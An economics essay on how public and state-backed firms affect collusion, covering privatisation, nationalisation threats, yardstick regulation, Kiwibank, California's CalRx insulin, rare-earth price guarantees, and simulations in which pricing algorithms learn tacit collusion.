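If the four private firms collude after the sale, the combined gains drop to 3,210, which is 17% less than before the sale. They would have a strong reason to try, since collusion would raise each firm's profit by a third. Before the sale, colluding alongside the public firm would have lowered the three private firms' profits by about 5%, if they had taken its output as given.

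Correia-da-Silva and Pinho reached the same conclusion more generally. Privatisation makes collusion easier to sustain, and it does harm whenever the firms collude afterwards, which they always can if they are patient enough. A government could therefore easily misjudge a sale if it considers only how the firms compete today.

### Idle capacity as a threat

A public firm may not have to sell anything to hold a price down. Suppose that in the earlier three-firm market, each unit costs the public firm 40, four times what it costs a private firm. The public firm will sell whenever the price is above 40. While the private firms compete, the price is 32.5, so the public firm produces nothing.

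If the private firms collude and charge 55, the plant starts up. Suppose it can make only 6 units. The cartel could accept this, cut its own output to 42 units and charge 52, which would earn each member 588. But it would do slightly better to make 60 units and hold the price just under 40, which would keep the plant shut and earn each member almost 600.

A plant that could supply only a tenth of the market therefore lowers the cartel's price by about 15. Such a small plant is enough because the cartel doesn't lose much profit by charging 40, since selling more makes up for much of the lower margin. A public firm with costs of 30 would need a larger plant, because the cartel would have to give up more profit to keep it idle.

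The threat limits the cartel but does not break it up, and each member still earns almost a fifth more than it would by competing. Because the price is already fairly low, a firm gains little by cheating, and the patience threshold falls from 4/7 to about 0.21. Somebody must also pay to maintain a plant that earns nothing. Taxpayers may well decide that the plant is useless, and the private firms would have every reason to encourage that view.

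Economists have also studied how spare public capacity can support collusion that benefits the public. Wen and Sasaki (2001) were the first to study collusion between a public and a private firm. In the agreement they considered, the public firm produces less than it would under competition, and in return the private firm produces more. According to Haraguchi and Matsumura (2017), in *Government-Leading Welfare-Improving Collusion*, idle public capacity makes this agreement more stable. This is presumably because the private firm is tempted to cut its output and raise the price, and the public firm can punish it by bringing the idle plant into use. Wen and Sasaki did not show that spare capacity breaks up private cartels, although the same plant could serve both purposes.

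### The threat to nationalise one firm

A government could threaten to take over a firm instead of building a plant. Delbono and Lambertini (2014), in *Nationalization as credible threat against tacit collusion*, suggested that the government announce that it will nationalise one of the firms if they collude, and what that firm would then aim for. The nationalised firm would maximise its customers' gains plus its own profit, and give some chosen weight to the private firms' profits.

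The threat is easiest to follow when products are identical. Suppose the government nationalises one firm in the three-firm market and tells it to maximise combined gains. The firm still has a unit cost of 10, so it produces until the price is 10 and the other two earn nothing. If all three had competed from the beginning, each would have earned 506.25 per period. Once the firms believe the threat, they will compete, and the government won't have to nationalise any of them.

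When products differ, the private firms keep some customers after nationalisation and might collude among themselves. Delbono and Lambertini showed that the government can make this unprofitable by choosing the right weight for private profits, but only if there are not too many firms. The limit is about six firms when the products hardly compete with each other. It rises as the products become more alike, and disappears when they are nearly identical. Above the limit, they suspect, the government would have to threaten to nationalise several firms at once.

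They consider the threat credible because nationalisation would leave the public better off. In their model, this is true even when the private firms are competing. In the three-firm market, the combined gains are 3,037.5 under the cartel, 3,796.9 under competition and 4,050 after nationalisation. But to deter collusion, the firms must believe that the government will nationalise one of them if they collude and won't if they compete. If nationalisation costs nothing, the government should go ahead in either case, so the threat gives the firms no reason to compete.

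A moderate cost would solve this. If nationalisation caused disruption that cost 500 per period, taking over a cartel would still be worthwhile, because the gain is 1,012.5, but taking over competing firms would not, because the gain is only 253.1. The firms could then believe both the threat and the promise. Delbono and Lambertini leave the purchase price out of the public's gains because it passes from the government to the owners. In practice, the government would have to raise the money through taxes, and owners would probably fight the takeover in court.

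They also assume that the government knows the firms' costs and demand, which it would need to recognise tacit collusion. A government that was often wrong would sometimes nationalise firms that had competed honestly, and other firms would learn that competing did not protect them.

### When the public firm joins the cartel

State-owned firms have taken part in many cartels. Mota, Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2020), in *Welfare-Improving Mixed Collusion*, list cases including a Spanish dairy cartel led by a state-owned firm, Tunisian banks, Egyptian cement and European rail freight. They then ask when a public firm that cares about customers would want to collude.

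In their model, one public and one private firm have the same rising costs. The public firm cares about its own profit and its customers' gains, and the private firm cares only about profit. The two firms bargain as equals over how much each will make. Take the market from the privatisation example, where the price is 100 minus total output, and suppose the public firm gives its profit and its customers' gains equal weight. If the firms compete, the public firm makes 50 units and the private firm makes 16.7. If they collude, each makes 33.3.

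Total output is the same, so customers pay the same price. But the public firm had been making many units that the private firm could have made more cheaply. Splitting production equally cuts the firms' combined cost by 20% and raises each firm's profit by a third. The private firm's owners benefit, and taxpayers might too, if the public firm passes its profit to the treasury.

The effect of collusion depends on how much weight the public firm puts on customers. Below about 39%, both firms cut output and raise the price, much as two private firms would. Between 39% and 50%, the private firm expands by more than the public firm cuts back, so the price falls slightly. Above 50%, total output falls again, but the combined gains of customers and producers still rise.

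Customers therefore benefit only within a fairly narrow range, and only if unit costs rise with output. If every unit costs the same to make, moving production from one firm to the other saves nothing. The model also assumes that the public firm's managers share the goals the government sets for them. Mota (2020), in *Essays on Collusion*, examined a different market, in which a public and a private retailer buy an essential input from a monopolist. In that market, collusion between the retailers never benefited consumers.

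Concern for customers also makes these agreements harder to keep. Mota and colleagues find that collusion is easiest to sustain when the public firm cares only about profit, with a patience threshold of 0.516. With equal weights, the threshold rises to 2/3 because the public firm is tempted to produce more and lower the price. The private firm is tempted to cut its output, the opposite of ordinary cheating.

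Haraguchi and Matsumura considered a more open arrangement, in which the government itself proposes how much each firm should make or charge. They mention that Japanese governments have often intervened in collusion. Very patient firms can reach an agreement that is better for the public when they choose quantities, because the private firm loses more if the agreement fails. Impatient firms can reach a better one when they choose prices, because breaking the agreement then brings a smaller immediate gain. They doubt that such agreements make sense in markets with many private firms, where competition already produces most of the benefit.

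The Portuguese bank case shows how hard it can be to establish what a public firm was doing. In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined fourteen banks €225 million for exchanging commercial data between 2002 and 2013. The largest bank was the state-owned Caixa Geral de Depósitos. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in July 2024 that exchanging such data could break competition law even if the banks had never agreed on prices, and Portugal's competition court upheld the fines that September. The banks escaped the fines in February 2025 because an appeal court in Lisbon held that the legal time limit had expired, but they had not disproved the authority's findings.

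The case does not show that the banks fixed their prices, but a state-owned bank that sends its rivals information about its lending is hardly a check on them. Like New Zealanders with State Fire, customers would also have struggled to tell whether similar prices at the state bank meant that it was competing or cooperating.

### Setting one firm's price from other firms' costs

In the American dispute over power rates, people judged other producers by the costs of one public producer. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a form of yardstick regulation that needs no public firm. It applies to similar firms that each have a local monopoly, such as water companies in different towns. The regulator sets each firm's price equal to the average cost of the others.

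Under this scheme, a firm's own costs don't affect its price, so it keeps all of any saving it makes. If the regulator based the price on the firm's own costs, becoming more efficient would only force the firm to charge less. Shleifer's regulator also doesn't need to know how cheaply each firm could operate, because the firms reveal this when they try to beat one another's costs.

Suppose three firms have unit costs of 8, 10 and 12. The first may charge 11, the average of the other two firms' costs. If it cuts its cost to 7, it still charges 11, and the others' prices each fall by 0.5.

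The firms can defeat the scheme by exaggerating together. If each adds 3 to its reported cost, every firm's price rises by 3:

| True cost | Price from honest reports | Reported cost | Price from exaggerated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 9 | 15 | 12 |

This kind of collusion may be easier to sustain than an ordinary cartel. A firm that breaks the agreement by reporting honestly lowers only the other firms' prices, so it gains nothing. The agreement is weaker if the firms must actually incur high costs, for example because the regulator checks their invoices, since any of them could then secretly become more efficient and keep the saving.

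An outside benchmark limits what the firms can gain by exaggerating their costs. Suppose the regulator includes a public firm with an audited cost of 10 in each average. The same exaggeration now raises each price by 2 instead of 3, because one of the three costs in each average hasn't changed. The regulator could remove the gain by using only the public firm's cost, but then every price would depend on how closely that firm's circumstances matched the others', which was the weakness of the Tennessee Valley Authority as a benchmark.

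The benchmark may be more useful as an alarm. Higher wages or fuel prices should raise the public firm's costs too, so if the private firms report an average of 13 while the public firm's cost stays at 10, the regulator has good reason to inspect the private firms' books. The alarm fails if waste raises the public firm's costs to the level the private firms report, or if its managers have joined the agreement.

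The table also shows why Shleifer's scheme is hard to apply to firms that operate in different conditions. If all the firms report honestly, the one with a cost of 12 may charge only 9. The regulator wants that pressure on a badly run firm, but a firm that serves a mountainous district where pipes are expensive may go bankrupt through no fault of its own. Regulators therefore have to adjust the figures for such differences, and firms can dispute each adjustment.

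### Waste and displaced firms

Critics often say that public firms are inefficient. Poyago-Theotoky finds no consensus on this among the many studies comparing public and private firms. One review favoured private ownership, but a more recent one pointed the other way. De Fraja gave a theoretical reason why a public firm might be more efficient. If a government values customers' gains as well as profit, a cost saving is worth more to it than to a private owner, so it has more reason to press its managers for one.

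An inefficient public firm can still limit a cartel's price. Suppose the public firm in the three-firm market can make any quantity at a unit cost of 25 and sells at cost. The price then cannot stay above 25, whatever the private firms agree. If the private firms compete, they make 45 units and the public firm makes the other 30, each of which costs 15 more than it would at a private firm.

Whether this waste is worthwhile depends on how the private firms would behave without the public firm. With the public firm in the market, the combined gains are 3,487.5, which is 450 more than under a private cartel but 309 less than under private competition. If the public firm has no other costs, it is worth opening when the chance of a cartel is above about 41%. The government could also keep a higher-cost plant in reserve that produces only when the price rises too far.

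A public firm that sells at cost in this way earns nothing towards its buildings and machinery. Somebody else has to pay for these, and using taxes to do so causes economic harm. Cremer, Marchand and Thisse found that requiring a public firm to break even limits how far it can increase output. A government therefore has to choose between a public firm that pays for itself and one that pushes the price down as far as possible.

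Displacing private firms may be a more serious problem than waste, because it can undo some of the benefit to customers. Suppose each private firm in the three-firm market has fixed costs of 250 per period, and a public firm always makes 30 units. If the three private firms compete, each earns 225 before fixed costs and so loses money. They would profit only by colluding, which would earn each of them 300 before fixed costs.

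If one firm leaves, the other two each earn 400 and can survive. The price settles at 30, which isn't much below the 32.5 customers paid before the public firm arrived. With only two firms left, the patience threshold also falls from 4/7 to 9/17.

A government can reduce this damage by making the public firm less aggressive while the others are competing. The public firm with rising costs makes only 18 units when the others compete, and each private firm earns 324, which covers its fixed costs, so all three stay and the price is 28. The government could also tell the public firm to give some weight to profit, or sell part of the firm. Matsumura showed in a 1998 model that a partly private firm produces less and leaves more of the market to its rivals, and that some private ownership improves the result unless the public firm is a monopoly.

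Economists disagree about what happens when new firms can enter freely. In one model, where firms set prices and sell differentiated products, privatisation may be the better long-run policy because it attracts more competitors. In another, where all potential entrants are domestic, the public firm should put no extra weight on profit. Both models assume free entry, so they are of limited use for an industry in which a new plant takes years to build.

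## Public and state-backed entrants at work, 2018 to 2026

New Zealand banking closely resembles the mixed oligopoly of economic theory, with four large private banks and a smaller state-owned one, Kiwibank. California's cheap insulin and the rare-earth mines financed by Japan and the United States are sponsored entrants. None of these entrants faces a proven cartel. Kiwibank competes with banks that may be colluding tacitly, California's insulin competes with the products of three dominant manufacturers, and the mines compete with one dominant supplier, China.

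### Kiwibank and the big four

Jim Anderton, the minister who pushed Kiwibank through a reluctant cabinet, complained that the Australian-owned banks were raising fees, closing branches in small towns and taking their profits abroad. Kiwibank opened in February 2002 with NZ$80 million of share capital and used New Zealand Post's counters. According to News Wire's *How Jim Anderton Gave New Zealand Its Own Bank* (2026), ANZ had launched a low-fee account a month earlier, and Anderton asked why it couldn't have afforded to do so before. State Fire's rivals had also cut prices early. However, one account at one bank is weak evidence about what most customers paid.

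Two decades later, the Commerce Commission, the country's competition authority, described a stable oligopoly in *Personal banking services* (2024). ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac held 85 to 90% of all registered banks' assets, and they watched each other's interest rates and matched them quickly. A bank that expects its rivals to match a better offer has little reason to make one, because it would give up margin and win few customers.

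Tacit collusion works this way, but ordinary caution can too. The Commerce Commission raised concerns about "accommodating behaviour", roughly a regulator's term for tacit collusion, but did not find that the banks had agreed on anything. The banks did compete hard for home loans from early 2022 to early 2023, while interest rates were rising fast.

Kiwibank was big enough for the four major banks to monitor, but the Commission thought it had too little capital and was too similar to them to be a maverick. The Commission recommended that the government find the bank more capital, which it considered the most promising way to disrupt the market in the short term.

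### A rate cut that nobody matched

Kiwibank had already tried undercutting the other banks in June 2020, when it lowered its variable home-loan rate from 4.4% to 3.4%. In *The nature of competition for personal banking services*, Ihaia, de Boer and Webber (2023) report that none of the four large banks cut its published variable rate in response, and that the gap lasted for more than a year. They also found no statistically significant response to Kiwibank's rates from ANZ, ASB or Westpac. BNZ did respond, lowering its one-year fixed rate by about 0.28 percentage points for each point that Kiwibank cut.

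These tests hold the other large banks' rates constant, so they leave out any influence that reaches ASB through BNZ. That influence would be small, about 0.08 points for a 0.28-point cut at BNZ. Such a cut lowers the average rate of ASB's three large rivals by 0.09 points, and ASB matches about 82% of a change in that average.

Kiwibank commissioned the study, and it stood to gain if regulators believed that small banks were at a disadvantage. The tests also cover only published rates, and the large banks often give borrowers private discounts, so some people may have benefited from Kiwibank's cut even if the advertised rate didn't change.

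Still, it made sense for a large bank to ignore the cut. Suppose it earns a margin of two percentage points on NZ$20 billion of variable-rate loans, or NZ$400 million a year. Matching a one-point cut would halve that income. The bank should match only if it would otherwise lose more than half of its variable-rate borrowers, and the Commission's survey found that 54% of customers had never changed their main bank.

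Private discounts make it even easier for a bank to ignore a competitor, because it can offer a better rate to only the borrowers who threaten to leave. New Zealand's fire insurers could not do this when they fought State Fire in 1905.

### Looking for capital

A bank needs capital to absorb losses on its loans, so it can't expand its lending indefinitely by offering low rates. Kiwibank's parent company, Kiwi Group Capital, put NZ$225 million into the bank in 2023, using money from the sale of its investment business, according to Scoop's *Kiwi Group Capital Invests $225 Million Into Kiwibank To Accelerate Growth*. In July 2025 the cabinet let the parent seek up to NZ$500 million more. The conditions, listed in the National Party's *Kiwibank gets green light to grow* (2025), included the government keeping at least 51% of the parent.

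Kiwibank's parent abandoned the share sale in December 2025, saying it was unlikely to agree acceptable terms with investors. The Reserve Bank had meanwhile reduced the equity that banks must hold. Kiwibank instead raised NZ$400 million by issuing subordinated notes, a kind of debt that counts towards its regulatory capital (Kiwibank, 2025).

If every NZ$100 of loans needed NZ$8 of capital, even the full NZ$500 million would have supported only another NZ$6.25 billion of lending. Kiwibank's NZ$38.9 billion of loans make up 6.3% of the market, so the new lending would have added about one percentage point to its share.

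Kiwibank (2026) reported that its lending rose by NZ$3.1 billion, or nearly 9%, in the year to June 2026, faster than at any of its major competitors. Its profit fell from NZ$191 million to NZ$174 million, mainly because it earned a lower margin. A public competitor that accepts a lower margin to win customers is doing roughly what its supporters wanted. But its market share has grown slowly. According to the NZ Herald, the bank had 5.7% of the market when its loans stood at NZ$32 billion.

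Kiwibank's cost to the public is harder to measure. In 2022 the government bought the bank's whole parent company for about NZ$2.1 billion from New Zealand Post, the national pension fund and the state accident insurer, so most of the money moved from one public body to another. The government now owns a profitable bank, and the real cost of expanding it is whatever else the government could do with the capital. In May 2026, RNZ's *Partial sell-off of Kiwibank back on the government's agenda* (2026) reported that ministers had asked for new growth plans, including partial privatisation, while a cabinet paper ruled out more public money for now.

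Private investors may be an awkward source of money for this purpose, because they would be buying into a very profitable industry to make it less profitable. This would not be a problem if the bank could win enough business to make up for the lower margins.

The most damaging criticism of Kiwibank came from Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, who said that after more than twenty years it is too small to put much pressure on prices. MPA's *NZ First's BNZ buyback plan* reports that he wanted the state to buy BNZ for "something above $7.5 billion" and merge it with Kiwibank. Kiwibank's supporters can answer that it never competed on equal terms. Ihaia and colleagues point out that for years the rules let the four large banks hold only about 70% of the capital that smaller banks needed for each dollar of lending. Peters's merger would solve the size problem but leave borrowers with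 four main lenders instead of five.

The election of 7 November 2026 left the question open. Nicola Willis, the finance minister who had promoted the capital raise, lost her seat. According to the Hindustan Times' *New Zealand Election Ends in Deadlock, Turns Outsider Into Kingmaker*, the governing parties had exactly half the seats in parliament after the final count and needed a small new party's support to stay in office.

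### California's insulin

Eli Lilly, Sanofi and Novo Nordisk control more than 90% of the world's insulin market. Three manufacturers are few enough to collude tacitly, but high American list prices don't prove that they do. The manufacturers return part of the list price as rebates to pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that decide which medicines many insurance plans cover. An uninsured patient may have to pay the full list price, while an insured one may pay a small fraction of it.

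California wanted to lower insulin prices, make them easier to understand, and supply people who could not afford the drug. It gave Civica, a non-profit drugmaker that American hospital groups founded in 2018, a $50 million contract to develop insulin for CalRx, the state's medicine label. Sales began on 1 January 2026, nearly three years after Governor Gavin Newsom announced the partnership.

Biocon Biologics already made the first insulin sold under the CalRx name, which Civica distributes while developing its own version. CalRx (2025) set the price of five pens at $45 for pharmacies and recommended a maximum of $55 for patients. Pharmacists can substitute it for Lantus, Sanofi's long-acting insulin. American Community Media's *California to Offer $11 Insulin* reported that pharmacists were paying $92.39 a pack for Lantus.

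California had distributed more than 120,000 insulin packs after seven months, but officials did not know how many had reached patients, according to KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin*. One San Francisco pharmacy had two boxes and had not dispensed either. A Sacramento pharmacist was short of Lantus and did not know a substitute existed. If each patient used one pack a month, 120,000 packs would have supplied about 17,000 people for the seven months. Nearly 3.7 million adults in California have diagnosed diabetes, though many don't need insulin.

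Comparing the CalRx price with insulin prices from a few years earlier would give the state far too much credit. All three large manufacturers announced deep list-price cuts in March 2023. Sanofi cut Lantus by 78%, so if the price after the cut was $92.39, a pack had previously cost about $420. About seven-eighths of the fall from $420 to CalRx's $45 happened before CalRx sold any insulin.

The manufacturers had a strong reason to cut prices apart from competition. From January 2024, a change in the law removed the limit on the rebates they owed to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, on medicines whose prices had risen faster than inflation. Keeping the old price of some insulins could have meant paying Medicaid more than the medicine cost. California announced its contract with Civica just after the three companies announced their cuts. Civica had announced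 its plans for cheap insulin in 2022, so the prospect of competition may have contributed, but the Medicaid change explains the timing better.

CalRx can more plausibly claim credit for the remaining gap of about $47 a pack. At that saving, it would have to replace about 1.06 million packs of Lantus for the savings to equal the $50 million contract, which would take around five years at the rate of the first seven months. This estimate is generous, since insurers often pay less than list price for Lantus. But the contract pays to develop a product that Civica could sell for much longer, including outside California.

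Geoffrey Joyce, a health-policy researcher at the University of Southern California, called the state's generic-drug effort largely symbolic because it covers few medicines and reaches few people. Elizabeth Landsberg, who runs the state department responsible, replied that agreements with three major wholesalers mattered more than the number of boxes dispensed, and that the state was trying to change how the market behaves. Four insurers had also agreed to cover the product. Landsberg's defence is reasonable for a new entrant, but rivals will have little reason to react until patients start switching.

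Civica's own version should make CalRx a more independent competitor. The state now relies on Biocon's factory and Biocon's willingness to supply it. It also depends on pharmacy benefit managers, who can keep a cheap medicine off their lists of covered drugs if an expensive one brings them larger rebates. Luma avoided a similar problem by selling its light bulbs in its owners' shops.

### Japan and Lynas

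Low-priced competition can also be a danger. China dominates the production of rare earths, a group of metals that includes the neodymium and praseodymium used in powerful magnets. In September 2010, when China supplied more than 90% of the world's rare earths, its shipments to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat.

Japan looked for a supplier that China did not control. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million in loans and equity to Lynas, an Australian company with a mine in Western Australia and a processing plant under construction in Malaysia. In return Lynas promised long-term supplies to Japanese customers.

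Prices collapsed soon afterwards, and Lynas nearly failed. Its Japanese lenders kept it alive by reducing the interest and postponing repayment. Lynas later became the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China, and China's share of Japan's imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. Lynas was not the only cause of that decline, because Japanese manufacturers had also found ways to use less of the metals.

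Japan still depends on China for most of its supply, and for nearly all of some of the scarcer metals. But a buyer with 40% of its supply secure can withstand an embargo much better than one with 10%. Japan gained this advantage through a loan it could expect to be repaid, although its lenders had to be far more patient than a commercial bank would have been.

### What a guaranteed price does

A dominant seller can threaten a newcomer by cutting its price. Suppose the seller makes 50,000 tonnes of a metal a year at a cost of $50 a kilogram. The newcomer makes 5,000 tonnes and needs $90 a kilogram, of which $60 covers running costs and the rest repays its lenders. At a world price of $100, both make money.

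The dominant seller now cuts the price to $55. The newcomer can't cover its running costs at that price, so it closes. If the closure lets the dominant seller raise the price to $120, it earns an extra $1 billion a year and recovers the cost of a one-year price cut in a little over two years.

A guaranteed minimum price makes this plan fail. If a government pays the newcomer the difference whenever the market price falls below $110 a kilogram, the newcomer stays open. The table compares a year at each price, assuming for simplicity that both firms' sales stay the same.

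| | Price of $100, no guarantee | Price of $55, no guarantee | Price of $55, guarantee of $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's profit | $50 million | −$175 million if it stays open | $100 million |
| Dominant seller's profit | $2.5 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| Public payment | – | – | $275 million |

The price cut costs the dominant seller $2.25 billion, about eight times what the government pays, because the seller has to sell ten times as much metal at the lower price. If it believes the government will keep paying, it has no reason to cut the price just to remove this newcomer.

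The dominant seller may not need to cut its price to keep a newcomer out, because lenders know that it could and may refuse to finance the newcomer's factory. A price guarantee helps before production starts by giving lenders a predictable income to lend against. A loan like Japan's pays for the plant but doesn't support the price of its output.

### The American guarantee for MP Materials

China restricted rare-earth exports again in April 2025. Three months later the US Department of Defense made a deal with MP Materials to secure magnets for the armed forces and civilian manufacturers. MP Materials was then the only American company mining rare earths, according to Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*.

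The US Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials and received a warrant to buy more shares at $30.03 each. According to Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Partnership with the US Department of Defense*, this could make the department the company's largest shareholder, with about 15%. The department also guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years.

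The guarantee covers material that MP stores as well as what it sells, according to the company's announcement in Magnetics Magazine, *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*. MP would therefore still have income if a rival took its customers.

The government pays the gap between $110 a kilogram and the market price on the amount covered. At a market price of $60, it would owe $50 a kilogram, or $50 million for every thousand tonnes. If MP produced 5,000 tonnes a year, the guarantee would cost $250 million annually, and in two years it would cost more than the government's shareholding. At a market price of $110 or more, it would cost nothing.

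The deal also includes a second magnet factory, which the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University expects to add 10,000 tonnes of annual capacity from 2028. The Defense Department promised that it or commercial customers would buy everything the factory makes for ten years. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion of financing, an early sign that the guarantees worked as intended. The factory was still unfinished in December 2026, so it was too soon to tell whether the deal had made Chinese export restrictions less effective.

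A serious objection is that taxpayers carry the risk of low prices while private investors own most of the company. China might also keep prices low for reasons unrelated to MP, such as helping its own magnet makers, and the American government would then go on paying for years. The best reply is that the public also shares in the gains, through its stock and the profit-sharing terms. MP also has a reason to cut its costs because, as in Shleifer's yardstick scheme, the price doesn't depend on them.

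The guarantee does less for others who want to compete with China. Magnet makers elsewhere get no discount from it, and another mining company can't use it to reassure its lenders. If prices fell to $60, that company could fail while MP still received $110.

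## Adding a public player to markets run by pricing algorithms, 2018 to 2026

In some markets, programs rather than managers now set prices. Economists have found in simulations that these programs can settle on high prices without communicating. A few researchers have added a public player to the simulated markets to see whether it would bring prices down.

### How a program arrives at a high price

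Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A program tries prices, records the profit each one earns, and comes to favour the prices that paid. It keeps its records in a table with a row for every situation it may meet and a column for every price it may charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program revises one cell:

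new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

For example, an estimate of 10 rises to 10.3 if the program earns 0.6 and its best estimate in the new situation is 12. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in case another price earns more. Programmers call this exploration, and they usually reduce it to almost nothing as training goes on.

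The weights in the formula come from the best-known experiment, which Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and each chose among 15 prices. A situation was the pair of prices they had charged in the previous period, so each program's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a perfect cartel about 1.93. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got an average price of about 1.78. At that price, each seller earns roughly 86% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring, close to the 85% in the original.

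Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price, and within a few periods both returned to the old level. This looks like tacit collusion backed by retaliation. Sellers in this market can sustain the cartel price if they give the next period's profit a weight of at least about 0.39, and the programs gave it a weight of 0.95.

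It is less clear how far this applies to real shops. The programs took about a million periods to settle, which is more than a century if prices change every hour. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning much to set prices. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites a study in which margins rose by almost a third where two nearby competitors had both adopted pricing software, and did not change significantly where only one had. The rise took a couple of years. Frick considers it an open question whether the stations' software learned in a similar way to the simulated programs.

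### The battery market

Abada and Lambin's *Algorithms in Power Markets* moved the experiment to electricity storage. In their market, a few companies each run a fleet of batteries for many households. Each company's program decides when to charge and discharge the batteries. It learns only from past market prices and its own results, and has no built-in information about how the market works or even that competitors exist.

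Battery operators make money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, which narrows the gap between the two prices. Suppose electricity costs 20 at night and 80 in the evening, and each unit moved from night to evening raises the night price by 1 and lowers the evening price by 1. Two competing operators would move 10 units each, leaving a price gap of 20. If they colluded, they would leave some of their batteries idle and move only 7.5 units each, which would keep the gap at 30.

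Abada and Lambin's programs quickly learned to do something similar. The researchers then added another player, possibly a regulator, that aimed to maximise the combined gains of everyone in the market or to minimise excess profits. To their surprise, it did not significantly discipline the other programs. Abada and Lambin do not give the size of the excess profit or of the player's effect on it.

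In a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, Zhang (2023) tested a welfare-maximising player again in Abada and Lambin's model and in a simpler one. The player did not bring the hoped-for improvement in either model. Limits on battery and output capacity did no better, but a suitable tax or a scheme of rewards and penalties looked promising.

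The theory of public firms explains part of the failure, since colluding fleets would cut back as a public fleet expanded. But a large enough public fleet should still close the price gap, so this alone can't explain why the effect was so small.

Abada and Lambin had more success with two other measures. One was to give each small battery its own independent program, so that no company controlled a large fleet. The other was to let a public body, such as the operator of the transmission grid, trade in the market while the programs were still learning, to teach them not to collude. They report that this disciplined the market substantially. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the version they published in *Management Science*, recommends decentralised learning or "adequate intervention during the learning process" in its abstract, which doesn't mention the player that failed.

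Australia has since had a rough natural test of decentralisation. Battery capacity in its main electricity market nearly tripled, and ownership of new renewable plants became more varied. Prices fell in every region in 2025, according to the energy regulator's findings in RenewEconomy's *Significant shift*, though more wind and solar power would have lowered them anyway. Officials had worried for some time that trading programs might collude. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, released a report on these programs in September 2025, more than a year after finishing it (PYMNTS's *Australia Warned of AI Collusion Risks in Power Market, AEMC Report Finds*, 2025). The commission judged that monitoring them would probably be too expensive (RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*).

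### Why training is the time to intervene

In the 2023 version, Abada and Lambin argue that the high prices could come from the pricing programs exploring too little rather than from clever strategy. If so, a public player has a better chance of lowering prices while the programs are still exploring.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a program chooses between holding back and competing based only on immediate profit. Its table lists an expected profit of 10 for holding back and only 8 for competing, because it happened to try competing when its rival was competing too. The rival now holds back, so competing would earn 12. With a weight of 0.15 on each new result, the program has to try competing five times before its estimate for competing passes 10. This takes about 100 periods if the program still chooses at random in 10% of them, and about 10,000 if it does so in 0.1%. If it has stopped choosing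 at random, the estimate stays at 8.

A public participant that trades during training can give the program those five good results early, for instance by holding back whenever the program competes. A public player that arrives later will find it harder to change the program's behaviour. Suppose its sales reduce the profit from holding back from 10 to 9, and the profit from competing from 12 to 11. Competing still earns more, but the program keeps holding back because its outdated estimate of the profit from competing is 8. The newcomer would have to reduce the profit from holding back to below 8 to make the program compete.

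Timing may not fully explain why one public player failed and the other succeeded. Abada and Lambin don't say in their summary that the failed player arrived late, and the two also had different jobs. The failed player, much like an ordinary public firm, pursued the public's gains in the market itself, while the successful one was there to influence what the programs learned.

A public teacher would also be hard to arrange. Firms may train their programs privately on simulated data, with no grid operator trading, and may retrain them whenever they like. If the programs learn in the live market, the teacher may have to stay for years.

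### Collusion or a failure to learn

Whether a public player should threaten the programs' profits or broaden their experience depends on why prices are high. The earlier models of public firms and patience thresholds are a reasonable guide if the programs punish undercutting, but the threshold has little bearing on programs that have never learned that undercutting is profitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found little sign of real punishment. They stopped the programs from learning and repeated the original test. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would have predicted. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price to the cartel level, its rival also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same path from every possible starting point, so their return after an undercut is not evidence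 of a response specific to undercutting.

The researchers also matched the programs against a scripted opponent that began by cooperating and would punish any undercutting forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. The researchers wrote two punishment strategies by hand that fit in the table, so the table was large enough to hold one. A single undercut was rarely profitable, but the best long-run plan against each program's actual partner would have earned 17.5% more on average, and the programs had stopped exploring before they could find it.

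Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, reached a similar view using programs that had no memory and so could not retaliate. These programs still cooperated if exploration faded too quickly, but not if it continued at a constant rate. In a further simulation, cooperation disappeared when more sophisticated programs played each other. A sophisticated program also earned more than a Q-learning rival, so a firm has good reason to replace the simpler kind. Abada and colleagues suggest that a firm's choice of an overly simple program might be a sign of tacit collusion.

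*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own sales and ignore rivals' prices. In one example, each of two sellers faces demand of 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price. If the two prices rise and fall together, each seller sees its demand drop by 0.6 for each increase of 1 in its own price. It concludes that its best price is 2.08, which is what a cartel would charge, while the competitive price is 1.56. A seller that knew the true demand could cut its price to 1.67 and earn about 7% more if its rival stayed at 2.08.

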